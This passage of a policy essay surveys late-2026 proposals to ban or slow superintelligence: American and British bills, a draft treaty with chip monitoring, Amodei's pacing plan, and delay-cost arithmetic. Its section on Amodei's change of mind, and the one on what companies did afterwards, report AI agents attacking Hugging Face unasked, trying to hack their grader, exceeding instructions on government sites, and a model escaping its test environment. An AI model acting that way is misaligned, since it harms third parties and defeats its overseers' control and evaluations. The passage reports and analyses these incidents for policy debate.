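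Some of their employees support it anyway. Fortune's *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down'’* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, who expects superintelligence to turn out either very well or very badly and doesn't want anyone to gamble on which. Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind engineer who was not speaking for the company, also supports it. He thinks the most likely outcome of the present course is an existential catastrophe. He called a ban a positive change "for the foreseeable future", a weaker position than the bill's permanent ban.

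Not every group that worries about superintelligence endorsed the bill. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, said the sponsors deserved credit but that "a more measured approach is necessary". Earlier that month he had called for an enforceable agreement between the United States and China. Casar acknowledged that others, including some in the technology industry, oppose a compulsory American pause without such an agreement. Two other members of Congress, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced a much milder bill, the Stop Rogue AI Act, on 3 September. Common Dreams reports that it would have a federal standards agency publish voluntary guidelines for using AI agents safely.

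President Trump rejects the whole approach. In the week of Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, he told the United Nations that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins". The second claim is true only if the winner would control what it had built, which the bill's supporters dispute.

Reason mainly objects that the bill punishes people for what a system could do, even if it has harmed nobody. The law already does this with explosives, because punishing people only after an explosion would be too late to prevent it. The same reasoning supports banning systems that could help kill millions of people, but not everything that can deceive a person, so the objection is right about deception. The sponsors could answer it by banning only dangerous levels of each ability.

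### After the midterm elections

The bill was always unlikely to pass in a Republican-controlled Congress, and it will lapse unless it passes before the session ends on 3 January 2027. Casar is already planning a smaller bill against *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI repeatedly designs and builds better AI. In an interview released on 11 November, eight days after the elections, he said this "skinny bill" should be a priority in the new Congress and that some Republicans might support it.

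A skinny bill would ban a method of building AI instead of a level of ability. Astra could stay on sale and AlphaFold would be unaffected. The method would be hard to define. When the interviewer asked how the ban would work, Casar pointed to the existing bill, which uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and never defines it. The term could cover an engineer having a model write some code for its successor, as well as a team of agents running a whole research project. Banning the first would stop ordinary work at every large AI company.

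### Sobel's bill

The British bill, drafted by the campaign group ControlAI, offers a way to separate those two cases. The *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* would ban AI research by systems that act with "material autonomy", meaning that they decide or strongly influence the aims, designs or methods of the research without a person approving these before each important stage. The engineer who asks for some code would be within the law if she had chosen the design. Someone who approved whatever the agents proposed might also be within the law, which is the kind of nominal control that worried Lazar and Pascal.

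The draft defines superintelligence as AI that can seriously harm British security because it can "neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. The definition doesn't mention how general the AI is or how it compares with humans. It would allow an AGI that did office work and obeyed the police, but it might ban a narrow hacking program that could cut off the army's communications. The "circumvent" condition is also easy to meet, so a prosecutor might argue that it covers a model on sale today if criminals can use the model to break into government computers without getting caught.

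Like the American bill, the draft also restricts precursors. It names four skills:

- breaking into computer systems
- manipulating people into causing serious harm
- acquiring enough money to pay for staff or infrastructure
- developing high-risk technology, such as weapons

A system has one of these skills only if it can use the skill independently, with no meaningful human direction. Deliberately making a system materially better at one of them would count as helping to develop superintelligence, and doing so recklessly could count too. Individuals could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater, and a court would normally have to order the model destroyed.

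Developers would also have to guard against harmless abilities that are likely to improve one of the four skills. A general-purpose model that gets better at repairing software usually gets better at attacking it too, so its developer might be unable to comply without giving up progress in programming. The makers of a mammogram reader would not have this problem, so the draft would burden general models far more than most narrow ones without having to define generality.

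Running a model that has these skills would not be a crime in itself, although ministers could order a company to restrict a dangerous one for six months at a time. The offences would cover only work done at least partly in Britain. Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London, could be affected, but a company that did all its work in California would not be. Sobel accepts in PoliticsHome's *Britain should lead a global ban on superintelligent AI* that his bill may not bring about an international agreement on its own, but it would require ministers to seek one and to host or co-host an international meeting on the subject every six months.

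### The letter and the government's refusal

Sobel introduced the bill on 8 September, telling the Commons that "no company, government or individual" knows how to keep superintelligent AI under human control (Out-Law's *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*). Three days later more than 70 MPs and peers, only about one in 20 members of the two Houses, wrote to the prime minister, Andy Burnham. They asked him to back the bill and to use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to pursue a global agreement. The group is unusually broad. Stan (2026), in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*, lists supporters from most of the main parties, including 15 former ministers and Robin Butler, a former head of the civil service.

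The government replied that the bill was not the right approach, though it is exploring other measures, according to BriefTea's *UK lawmakers urge Andy Burnham to ban superintelligent AI*. The government set out its approach on 28 September in an answer to Zac Goldsmith, a Conservative peer who had signed the letter. Existing regulators deal with most AI "at the point of use", and Britain's AI Security Institute studies the risks of frontier models with counterparts abroad (UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)). In July a minister told the Lords about a planned bill to make regulation more favourable to growth (Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026)).

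Regulating AI at the point of use works well for narrow systems, because a medical regulator knows how to judge a program that reads mammograms. But it does little about a system that escapes during testing, before anyone has put it to use. The governing Labour Party seemed to recognise this in 2024, when its manifesto promised "binding regulation" of the few companies that build the most powerful models. *AI safety* (Rough, 2026), a briefing for MPs, notes that the government had still not introduced such a law by October. *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) reports that the government cannot agree on how far its rules should go.

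Some alternatives to a ban don't depend on defining superintelligence. Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, in *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), called for a single AI regulator with powers over the whole supply chain. Sobel chairs that committee, so he evidently sees such a regulator as compatible with a ban.

Private members' bills like Sobel's rarely become law, because they get little parliamentary time and usually lack government support. The Commons had scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for 13 November. *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI* (Davies, 2026) describes a debate planned for 19 November as the first on this subject in the Commons chamber, which suggests that MPs had not reached Sobel's bill on the 13th. Lake, a Welsh nationalist MP, planned to call for binding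 rules on the most powerful AI systems.

### Drawing the line between narrow and general systems

The two bills differ most clearly in how they would treat particular systems. This comparison is based on their published wording, which a court might interpret differently.

| System | American bill | British draft |
|---|---|---|
| Transpara, which rates mammograms | Legal | Legal |
| A virology model that could help design a weapon, but only under a scientist's direction | Banned | Probably legal, since it does not act independently |
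| A program that trades shares by itself and makes large profits | Probably legal | Improving it could be a crime |
| GPT-6 Astra, as sold in 2026 | Probably banned | Probably legal to sell |
| A much more capable successor to Astra | Paused, and probably banned | Probably a crime to build in Britain |

The bills' difference over the trading program is a side effect of the British draft's concern about AI that pays for its own expansion. Their difference over the virology model is more serious. The British draft's test of independence protects tools that people direct, as Aguirre wants, but this includes tools directed by a terrorist, although other laws would still apply to the terrorist.

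A legislature could instead try to measure breadth directly, as the American definition does with "most domains or tasks", but there is no official list of tasks. A model that excelled only at programming would cover a quarter of a list with one entry each for programming, nursing, teaching and cooking, but it might cover most of the list if each programming language had its own entry.

Compute is much easier to measure, but training a narrow system can also take a lot of it. ESM3, a protein model released in 2024, took about 10²⁴ operations to train, a tenth of the American threshold. A successor trained with ten times as much compute would fall under the pause even if it only modelled proteins. A law based on compute therefore needs an exemption for specialised systems, and legislators would still have to define them.

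### A draft treaty

Neither the United States nor Britain could stop superintelligence alone. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the successor to the Singularity Institute that Karnofsky criticised in 2012, have drafted an agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China, which they presented at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Their paper, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimates that an American pause would gain only about six months before a Chinese company caught up. If China paused too, it might take a couple of years for someone else to catch up.

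| Training compute | Rule under the draft |
|---|---|
| Below 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| From 10²² to 10²⁴ | Approval in advance, monitoring, and approved methods only |
| Above 10²⁴ | Prohibited |

The upper limit is a thousandth of Aguirre's cap. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, took about four times as much computation as the limit allows. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train another on that scale.

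Inspectors would enforce the limits by controlling chips. Governments would search for existing AI chips using sales records, electricity use, intelligence and whistleblowers, and they would track new ones from the factory. Outside monitored sites, nobody could keep more computing power than that of 16 Nvidia H100 chips, which were worth about $500,000 in 2025. At first, inspectors would need continuous physical access to the monitored chips to check that they were running existing models and not training new ones. Later, the chips might be able to report this automatically.

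The limit of 16 chips is consistent with the limits on training. An H100 can do about 10¹⁵ operations a second, and training typically achieves perhaps half of that. At that rate, 16 chips would take two weeks to do 10²² operations and about four years to do 10²⁴. A small laboratory could therefore train small models without an inspector, but a secret project to train a much larger model would need many more chips or several years.

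Countries that broke the agreement would first face diplomatic pressure and economic sanctions. If those failed, members could take other steps to "disrupt, slow, or impede" the work. The draft compares this to past action against countries that violated arms-control agreements, which has included air strikes on nuclear facilities.

The coalition would lift the restrictions once the danger had passed. Possible conditions include years of success at solving AI control problems and agreement among experts that the methods would work on a superintelligence. Under the draft, the halt could last decades.

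### What would make the treaty fail

Better training methods are the most predictable threat. The draft cites an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by two-thirds each year. The largest group of chips that can safely go unmonitored would shrink at the same rate, from 16 to about five after one year, two after two years and less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to watch ordinary computers, which the draft describes as both impractical and wrong.

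They would therefore restrict research as well as training. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills, and inspectors could interview them and protect whistleblowers. They also want exemptions for safe, specialised AI such as self-driving cars. But narrow and general research are harder to separate than narrow and general systems. The weather model AIFS and large language models both use transformers, so a meteorologist who found a much more efficient transformer would improve storm forecasts and might also make superintelligence cheaper to build. The coalition would have to forbid that work, keep the result secret, or accept the risk.

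A secret government project could also defeat the agreement, as could a country that never joined and acquired enough chips. Even a mistaken suspicion of a secret project could end the agreement, because leaders would have to decide whether to keep their promise or try to build superintelligence first.

The treaty may also come too late. Its writers warn that limits on training are not enough once an AI can do much of the work of AI research, because people could use it to find more efficient methods. Governments would then have to control how people use existing models, which requires far more intrusive inspection. METR's estimate suggests this point may already be close. The draft's writers admitted in 2025 that governments lacked the political will for even the less intrusive version. Trump and Xi have discussed AI since then, but neither has proposed a halt.

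## The September 2026 call to slow down and the cost of waiting

AI companies could choose to slow down without a law or a treaty. On 12 September 2026, four days after Sobel introduced his bill, Amodei (2026), the head of a leading AI company, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that all AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Earlier that year, he had called the idea of substantially slowing AI "fundamentally untenable".

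Amodei gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that since about the summer, AI had been advancing "drastically faster", mainly because AI models were helping to build their successors. The second was that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Nobody had asked them to, and the attack had nothing to do with their task. The agents also tried to hack the program grading them. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. That is only a forecast, but the incident shows that agents can already work together on something their developer never wanted.

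He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models were too weak to have the faults that researchers needed to study. Today's models can deceive people and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can use any extra time to find out why they do it and how to train them differently.

### What would slow down, and who would check

Amodei's plan would not halt training. It has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

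- Each leading company gives outside evaluators about the same access as its employees, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
- Democratic governments try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step at once. On 30 November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) outlined a possible law. Its most original part is a waiting period. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to help develop the next one. At present, it can do so as soon as training ends, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds up the one after that. During the wait, the company could still use its older models, and an agency could extend the period.

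Anthropic has adopted a shorter version as an experiment, with a 14-day wait instead of the recommended 60 to 90 days. It has also delayed the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the shorter wait to pressure from investors and competitors.

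The best available estimate of these measures' effects comes from the AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that waiting 60 to 90 days would delay AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by about 3.5 to 5 months. The 14-day version would delay it by about four weeks if Anthropic kept to it throughout. Postponing pretraining would delay dangerous abilities by only two or three days, because research would continue in the meantime. These figures are medians from a model with very wide uncertainty. Lifland wants a much longer slowdown but still considers the 14-day wait worthwhile.

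Häggström had compared Amodei's first essay to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 km/h and proposing to slow to 50, when the driver ought to stop. After the second essay, Häggström (2026) revised the slower speed from 50 to 85 in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*. He supposes that six more generations of Claude might be enough to reach a critical level of ability. A 14-day wait for each generation would add up to 84 days.

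### What the companies have done since

Altman replied on the day the essay appeared. Reece (2026) quotes him in *Pacing the frontier* as agreeing "that we need to pace the frontier" and promising to give evaluators the same access. Murphy (2026) reports in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* that Musk also backed the call. In *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, the blogger Trent (2026) names Hassabis as another supporter and suspects that Anthropic is using fear as marketing.

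In August, before the September call to slow down, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused its most advanced training runs and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its test environment. The day before Amodei's essay, *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026) reported that Altman had talked to his staff about a joint voluntary pause with rival companies.

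In late September OpenAI again paused training of its latest models, after its agents went beyond their instructions while searching government websites. In one case they reposted public information from the Securities and Exchange Commission elsewhere online. Condon (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*, quotes the company's promise to resume "only when we are confident that we have additional safeguards". OpenAI also said it expected to pause again.

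On 29 September OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a one-page White House accord that calls for outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding", which means no court can enforce it. Amodei called it only "a start" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). On the same day OpenAI presented products meant to make AI more persistent and independent, including a new personal assistant.

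AI companies have kept releasing new models, and the autumn's results show no slowdown. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, and OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by the middle of the month. On an index that Epoch AI compiles from many benchmarks, Fable 5.2 scored 174, five points above the record that GPT-6 Astra had set after its release in early September. The record had previously been rising by about 14 points a year, or fewer than three points over the same length of time. One release is a noisy measure, though, and Anthropic must have done much of the work on Fable 5.2 before the essay was published.

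Anthropic itself has sped up, according to the METR assessment that AP (2026) reported on 5 November. Two weeks later the company sold shares to the public for the first time.

### Who decides when developers set the pace

METR's assessment is also an early test of whether outside evaluators can hold a company to its promises. The evaluators saw a lot of private information and could publish their overall conclusions. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on the points that matter most.

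The evaluators still disagreed with Anthropic in public. In *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that Anthropic's July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

An embedded evaluator who finds a problem can report it but cannot make the company act on it. Amodei compares these evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics, replies in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that bank supervisors are effective because the government can punish the bank. Karpf also thinks Amodei's moral concerns will always conflict with his financial interests, and points out that Amodei did not delay selling Anthropic's shares. He concedes that the warning about commercial pressure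 is right, and concludes from it that the industry should not regulate itself.

Amodei has partly accepted this. The law he outlines would make evaluators compulsory and let the government block a model's training, internal use or release. *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that he also wants states to be free to pass stricter rules and does not want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. But until such a law exists, Anthropic decides how long to wait and when its safeguards are good enough.

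The companies would also have trouble setting a common pace on their own, because competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products. According to Lawfare, uncertainty about these rules discourages companies from cooperating on safety, and the problem is most acute for a coordinated pause. Amodei says some kinds of coordination will need government support for this reason. The AI workers who appealed to the US government in July similarly wrote in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) that each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone.

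Lazar and Pascal would probably classify all this as guardrails. Amodei writes that society must have a say in *how* people use AI, and that a slower pace would give people time to deliberate, but he doesn't offer society a say in whether anyone builds AGI. He still considers stopping or pausing infeasible and undesirable. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be safe, which leaves the decision to stop with the company.

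A better argument for his approach is that governments are slow. Amodei's earlier essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares them to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. A company can adopt a waiting period in an afternoon, though it can abandon one just as quickly.

### The plan to wait until 2040

Building AGI later differs from never building it, although the two look the same during the wait. Under a 14-day delay, the next model is still expected. The Sanders–Casar bill would ban superintelligence permanently. *AI 2040: Plan A*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 proposal, falls between them. It proposes a delay of more than a decade, with an intended arrival date.

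The group was already well known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which superintelligence leads to human extinction or to a permanent concentration of power. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote it. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group does not believe people can prevent superintelligence, only slow it down until the world is ready.

In the new scenario, the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement by AI, and each verifies that the other is complying. Companies have to reveal more about their work, and more companies and countries share in AI's power. Researchers use the time to learn how to make AI reliably do what people want, and governments keep the process reversible. Superintelligence arrives in 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a wish list, in contrast to the group's earlier prediction.

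In this scenario, the economy still grows extremely fast during the wait, and only 8% of Americans are in paid work by the mid-2030s. "We're not exactly de-growthers," Kokotajlo told Semafor. If the scenario is realistic, AI could transform the world well before superintelligence. That would not show that narrow AI is enough, because systems that replace most paid workers must be very general, and many would count as AGI.

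The plan also has a fallback. Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that the United States is serious, then try hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing.

Plan A would only delay superintelligence, even for someone who never wants it built. For now, a delay suits her as well as it suits someone waiting for proof of safety, since it leaves the question open. But it could also make superintelligence harder to refuse in practice, because by 2040 most people might depend on systems one step short of it.

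### The case for building it

Amodei's October 2024 essay, *Machines of Loving Grace*, describes the benefits he expects from AI that would be smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and could run as millions of copies, "a country of geniuses in a datacenter". He thinks such AI could fit 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. He doesn't expect instant results, because experiments take time and some problems lack data.

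He says that would be enough to prevent or treat nearly all infectious diseases, eliminate most cancer and perhaps double the human lifespan. He also hopes for effective treatments for most mental illness and for very fast growth in poor countries. In September 2026 he repeated that AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, which gives him a personal reason to care about the date.

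Clinical trials take years, but Amodei argues that many are slow because the drugs barely work, so doctors need many patients to detect any benefit. A drug that cured nearly everyone could be proven effective much faster. That is true for some diseases, but not for those that progress slowly, such as lung scarring. Curing most major diseases by 2036 would require nearly every step to go unusually well.

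The philosopher Nick Bostrom did much to make people worry about superintelligence with his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, but his *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares building it to a risky operation on a patient who will otherwise die. Everyone alive today will eventually die, most of them of ageing, and superintelligence might prevent that.

His simplest calculation compares building superintelligence with never building it. The average person has about 40 years left. If people kept the low death rate of healthy young adults for ever, they would live about 1,400 years on average. Building superintelligence therefore raises a person's expected lifespan whenever

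(1 − *P*) × 1,400 > 40

where *P* is the chance that it kills everyone. The condition holds for any *P* below about 97%.

Much of the disagreement between Häggström and Bostrom is about how much there is to gain. Häggström's taxi passengers faced a 1% risk to save five minutes, while Bostrom's patient accepts a far greater risk to gain centuries of life. But the 97% figure assumes that superintelligence would end ageing and that nothing else ever will. It also leaves out people not yet born and anything a person values besides a long life, such as the survival of her grandchildren.

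Bostrom acknowledges that never building superintelligence is the wrong comparison for most purposes, so the rest of the paper asks when to build it. On his assumptions, even large risks are often worth taking, but waiting can be better if the delay makes superintelligence safer. In many of his cases, it is best to move quickly until the system is nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully, which he calls "swift to harbor, slow to berth". Like Amodei, he expects extra time to be most useful once researchers have advanced systems to study. He warns that a badly designed pause could do more harm than good.

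### What a year of waiting costs

A much simpler calculation than Bostrom's shows that the disagreement depends on how much delay would reduce the risk of catastrophe. About 62 million of the world's 8.2 billion people die each year. Suppose that AGI would prevent all of those deaths if it went well and kill everyone if it went badly. Waiting one more year would then mean 62 million preventable deaths, but it would save an expected 8.2 billion lives multiplied by the reduction in the chance of catastrophe. Waiting is therefore worthwhile if a year of safety research reduces that chance by more than 62 million ÷ 8.2 billion, or about 0.76 percentage points.

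Now suppose the risk is 10% today and each year of work removes a fifth of the remaining risk. The first year reduces it from 10% to 8%, which saves 164 million lives on average and easily justifies the wait. Later years reduce it by less, with a drop of 0.82 percentage points in the fifth year and 0.66 in the sixth, so the best time to build is after five years. The table applies the same made-up risk to other assumptions.

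| Assumption | Cost of one year's delay | Fall in risk that justifies it | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| AGI would prevent every death | 62 million lives | 0.76 points | 5 years |
| AGI would prevent half of all deaths | 31 million lives | 0.38 points | 8 years |
| Narrow AI would prevent half of those anyway | 15.5 million lives | 0.19 points | 11 years |
| AGI would prevent half of all deaths, and 10¹⁶ future people count equally | 31 million lives | 0.0000003 points | 71 years |
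| The same, but AGI would also remove a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes | 31 million lives and 0.1% of humanity's future | 0.1 points | 14 years |

This slightly overstates the loss from waiting, because some of the people who die during the delay would have died in the catastrophe anyway. Correcting for this does not change the waits in the table.

The more deaths narrow AI can prevent, the fewer remain that only AGI could prevent, and the longer it makes sense to wait before building AGI. The table's assumption about narrow AI is optimistic, since narrow AI has so far improved cancer detection and the study of proteins but has not produced an approved drug. General-purpose models short of AGI might do more. Any disease they can cure also strengthens the case for waiting, as long as people can still use these models during a pause.

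Counting future generations makes a far greater difference. Häggström cites Bostrom's estimate that 10¹⁶ people are still to come. With that many, even a tiny reduction in the risk of extinction outweighs tens of millions of deaths. The main reply, shown in the last row, is that waiting also endangers future people if a pandemic or a nuclear war could end humanity and AGI would prevent it. Aaronson gave a similar reason for accepting some risk from AI.

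The least certain number is how much safer a year of waiting would make AGI, which nobody has measured. If each year removed only a twentieth of the remaining risk, the first year would reduce it by half a percentage point, and under the table's first assumption it would be best to build at once. Amodei believes that one or two extra years could greatly reduce the danger, while Lifland thinks the safety work needs many. Both expect waiting to help, but someone who thinks that safety research has stalled, or that the risk was always negligible, would see no benefit to weigh against the deaths during the delay.

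By this measure, the 14-day wait Anthropic has promised needs to reduce risk only slightly to be worthwhile. If it delays AGI by four weeks, it would lead to at most 4.8 million deaths, even if AGI would prevent every death in the world. Lowering the risk of catastrophe by one chance in about 1,700 would offset that loss.

These calculations treat all lives as equal and interchangeable, which many people would reject. The people who die during a delay are mostly old or ill, and they would have the strongest reasons to hurry. Bostrom finds that giving extra weight to the worst off favours building sooner. But failing to save someone is morally different from exposing her to a new danger without her consent, which was the point of Häggström's taxi example. A public that cared about consent could reasonably wait longer than the calculations suggest.

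### The race with China

The arithmetic also assumes that whoever waits controls the date. If a rival carries on, a country can wait only as long as its lead lasts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty put America's lead at about six months, far shorter than any wait in the table.

Trump concludes that there should be no wait at all. In September he said that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". He said of those who want a slowdown, "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot". Anthropic also takes the rivalry with China seriously. It has described a future in which Chinese companies overtake America by exploiting gaps in chip controls, and authoritarian governments then use the best models for repression.

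Amodei thinks the United States can be somewhat cautious because it is ahead and has other ways of holding China back. He supports three bills to tighten controls on chips. Tighter controls fit his plan for a slowdown among democracies, but they may make an agreement with China harder to reach. China's leaders might doubt the motives of a country that proposes a joint slowdown while trying to cut off their supply of chips.

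It is also unclear whether China is racing to build AGI. Its government's main AI policy, the "AI Plus" plan of August 2025, focuses on putting AI to use. It aims for more than 70% adoption of AI devices and agents by 2027 and more than 90% by 2030, in fields such as manufacturing and health care. This resembles the strategy of transforming an economy by applying AI widely, without waiting for AGI. Some Chinese companies are more ambitious. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has long named AGI as the company's goal, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said in September 2025 that his company was aiming beyond AGI, at superintelligence.

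The two strategies can support each other, since wide use pays for better models. A published plan wouldn't reveal a secret project. But the evidence doesn't show that the Chinese government is committed to reaching AGI first whatever the consequences, as the strongest version of the rivalry argument assumes. If American leaders believe China has made that commitment and speed up in response, they may lead China to make it.

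China has publicly responded to talk of an AI race by calling for cooperation. In July 2025 its premier, Li Qiang, proposed a global AI organisation and warned against AI becoming an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. Such an organisation would also give China more influence over the rules, so the proposal is weak evidence of how much China would give up for cooperation.

Talks between the United States and China have produced modest results. When Xi visited Washington in September 2026, he and Trump agreed to share information about the dangers of AI, and the White House announced a hotline for reporting incidents. They met again in Shenzhen in November. Catherine Thorbecke's *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) reports that Trump spoke of agreement on "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account of the meeting that both countries should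 keep AI "always under human control".

Neither government has agreed to limit training, share control of chips or admit inspectors, all of which Plan A or the draft treaty would require. A hotline could still be useful, because a quick explanation might prevent a war if a swarm of American AI agents attacked a Chinese power company.

### Doubts that superintelligence is near

Cal Newport, a computer scientist at Georgetown University, doubts that superintelligence is close enough for a delay to matter, as everyone in this argument so far assumes. In his August 2025 *New Yorker* article *What If A.I. Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, he argued that making language models larger no longer produced the big improvements of earlier years, that companies had turned to refining existing models for particular tasks, and that GPT-5 was only a modest improvement. He has also questioned whether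 a model that learned programming from human code could design AI that people could not.

Part of this argument is now out of date, because the mathematical results of 2026 show that learning from people does not limit a system to what people can already do. Progress did not level off after GPT-5 either. METR found that AI has sped up Anthropic's research, which is evidence that the process Newport doubted has at least partly begun.

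But speeding up research is still far from doing all of it. Amodei himself says AI cannot yet build its successor without human help, though he thinks it may soon be able to. METR cautions that much of the evidence it saw has several plausible interpretations. A sceptic can accept every result of 2026 and still expect progress to slow when it reaches work that computers cannot check, such as deciding which questions are worth asking.

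Waiting would do much less harm if the sceptics are right. If nobody can build superintelligence for 30 years, a ten-year ban on it would delay no cures and prevent no catastrophe, so it would be mostly symbolic. A broad pause on training would do more harm, because it would hold back ordinary improvements to the models people already use, and Newport thinks those improvements are most of what AI has to offer.
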